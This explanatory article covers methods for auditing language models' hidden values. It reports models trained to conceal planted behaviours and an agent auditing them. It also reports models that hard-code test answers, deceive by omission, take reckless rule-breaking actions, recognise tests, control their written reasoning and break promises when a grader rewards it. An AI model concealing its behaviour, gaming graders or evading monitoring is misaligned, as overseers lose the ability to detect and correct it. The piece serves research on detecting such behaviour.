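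Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and had an AI agent investigate them. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and being sceptical of AI regulation. For each behaviour, they trained Llama 3.3 70B once with example conversations and once with invented documents describing the behaviour. They then made two versions of each resulting model, using a different method for each version to teach it not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

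A second adapter was trained to conceal the behaviour while the adapter that held the behaviour stayed frozen, so the behaviour and the model's reports about it depended on different weights. What a model does and what it reports about itself can therefore change separately, which makes asking it about its values a poor test.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated each audit 16 times.

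| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, in varied conversations | 53.2% |
| Finishing answers that begin in varied ways | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods used a separate model to write many different prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, these methods did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator often didn't use them, or used them on text that the model would probably have written anyway.

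Tools that inspect or change a model's activity helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training in concealment. For these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, the same tools made audits slightly less successful than chat alone.

Part of the problem was that the investigator didn't know how to use the evidence. One model wrote programs that gave memorised answers to known tests instead of solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the investigator then asked general questions about coding. Steering towards honesty did more harm because models confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

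A clue from inside the model could be very useful when the investigator followed it up. In one version of the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone. With an autoencoder, the investigator noticed features related to regulation, asked about specific policies, and succeeded in 8. With two of the methods based on varied prompts, the investigator succeeded in 15.

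These rates may be a poor guide to audits of ordinary models. Ten guesses is generous, and fine-tuning a model for one behaviour seems to leave a small, recognisable trace in its activity. Values that a model acquires throughout pretraining and post-training could be more widely spread and harder to find. But a more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools.

### What laboratories find in their own models

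AI companies report some of their own audits in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers a review of training data, an automated audit of behaviour and an analysis of the model's internal activity. The automated audit found slightly more misaligned behaviour than in Claude Opus 5 but less than in Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was also unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If a model can control its written reasoning, auditors have more reason to examine its internal activity as well as its text.

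Companies have used such analyses to interpret particular actions. Anthropic found that when Mythos 5 took reckless actions to help a user, its internal activity indicated that it was aware of breaking the rules. Anthropic also investigated cases of deception by omission in Claude Opus 4.5 by monitoring features and by sampling text from characters other than the assistant. Sampling from other characters is a sensible precaution when preferences depend on the character.

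Some of this work includes a causal test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represented tasks differently depending on how easy they were to cheat on. The difference grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about the grader, the process that scores its answers. Steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the model was using that representation.

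Other results are harder to interpret. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 recognised a test. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that this recognition was connected to something the model chose to do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of transcripts reached that score, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but that Anthropic said little about how the recognition changed the model's behaviour. A model that recognises a test might behave better, worse or just more cautiously.

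Auditors could also adapt the random-label control by swapping the internal evidence between unrelated transcripts and running the judge again. This would show how often the judge reports a connection where none exists.

### Does honesty depend on the grader?

If a model recognises tests, it might behave honestly because it expects a grader to reward honesty. In a simple model of this, let D be +1 if the model believes its developers want it to keep a promise and −1 if it believes they want it to break the promise. Let G be the same for the grader. The log-odds of keeping the promise are then

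y = c + aD + bG

where c is the model's general tendency to keep promises, and a and b measure how much it is influenced by its developers and by the grader. In most tests, the model has reason to believe that both want the same thing. D and G are then equal, and the auditor can measure only the sum a + b. To compare a with b, the auditor has to make the model believe that the two parties disagree.

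Højmark and colleagues did this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty while the grader rewarded finishing the task. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents never described how an AI system behaved, so the model couldn't copy behaviour it had read about. They avoided stating the preferences in a prompt because models often recognise that as a test.

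They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with the difference b − a calculated from the simple model.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | b − a |
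|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.4 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 2.1 |

In the late version, the grader's supposed wishes had much more influence than the developers'. An auditor who tested only the copy in the right-hand condition would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time and might have concluded that it valued honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

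To check the method, the researchers trained one copy of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please users, one to please OpenAI's leadership and one to please the grader. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three harder sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way. The method also detected a large change in a copy that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. When the documents reversed what the grader and another party wanted, the share of that copy's programs written in the grader's preferred style shifted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

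The o3 results come from a single training run, not from the model OpenAI released. Fine-tuning on the documents might also change more than the intended beliefs. If the method finds no effect in a new model, the auditor can't tell whether the grader has no influence or the documents failed to change the model's beliefs. The test doesn't locate the grader's influence in particular weights or features, but it does show what the model's honesty depends on, which is often what an auditor most wants to know.

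### A checklist for claims about values

The evidence an auditor needs depends on what exactly they want to claim.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model's activity contains information about the value | A probe works on new cases and on topics left out of training, and does much better than the same probe with random labels |
| The model learned to represent the value | The probe also does better than one on an untrained network or a text encoder, and its score changes with the preference when the task stays the same |
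| The model uses this representation | Steering changes choices as predicted, and equally strong edits in random directions do not |
| The model depends on it | Removing it weakens the preference and leaves other abilities intact |
| The value holds beyond the default assistant | The same choices appear with other characters, contexts and languages |
| The value doesn't depend on a grader | The choices stay the same when the model believes that the grader wants the opposite |

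Someone who only wants to monitor a preference can use a direction that the model doesn't depend on, as long as that direction keeps tracking the preference in new situations. Showing that a model has lost a dangerous preference is much harder. The auditor would also have to search for other copies of the preference, have the model play characters that might bring it back, and measure how quickly training restores it.
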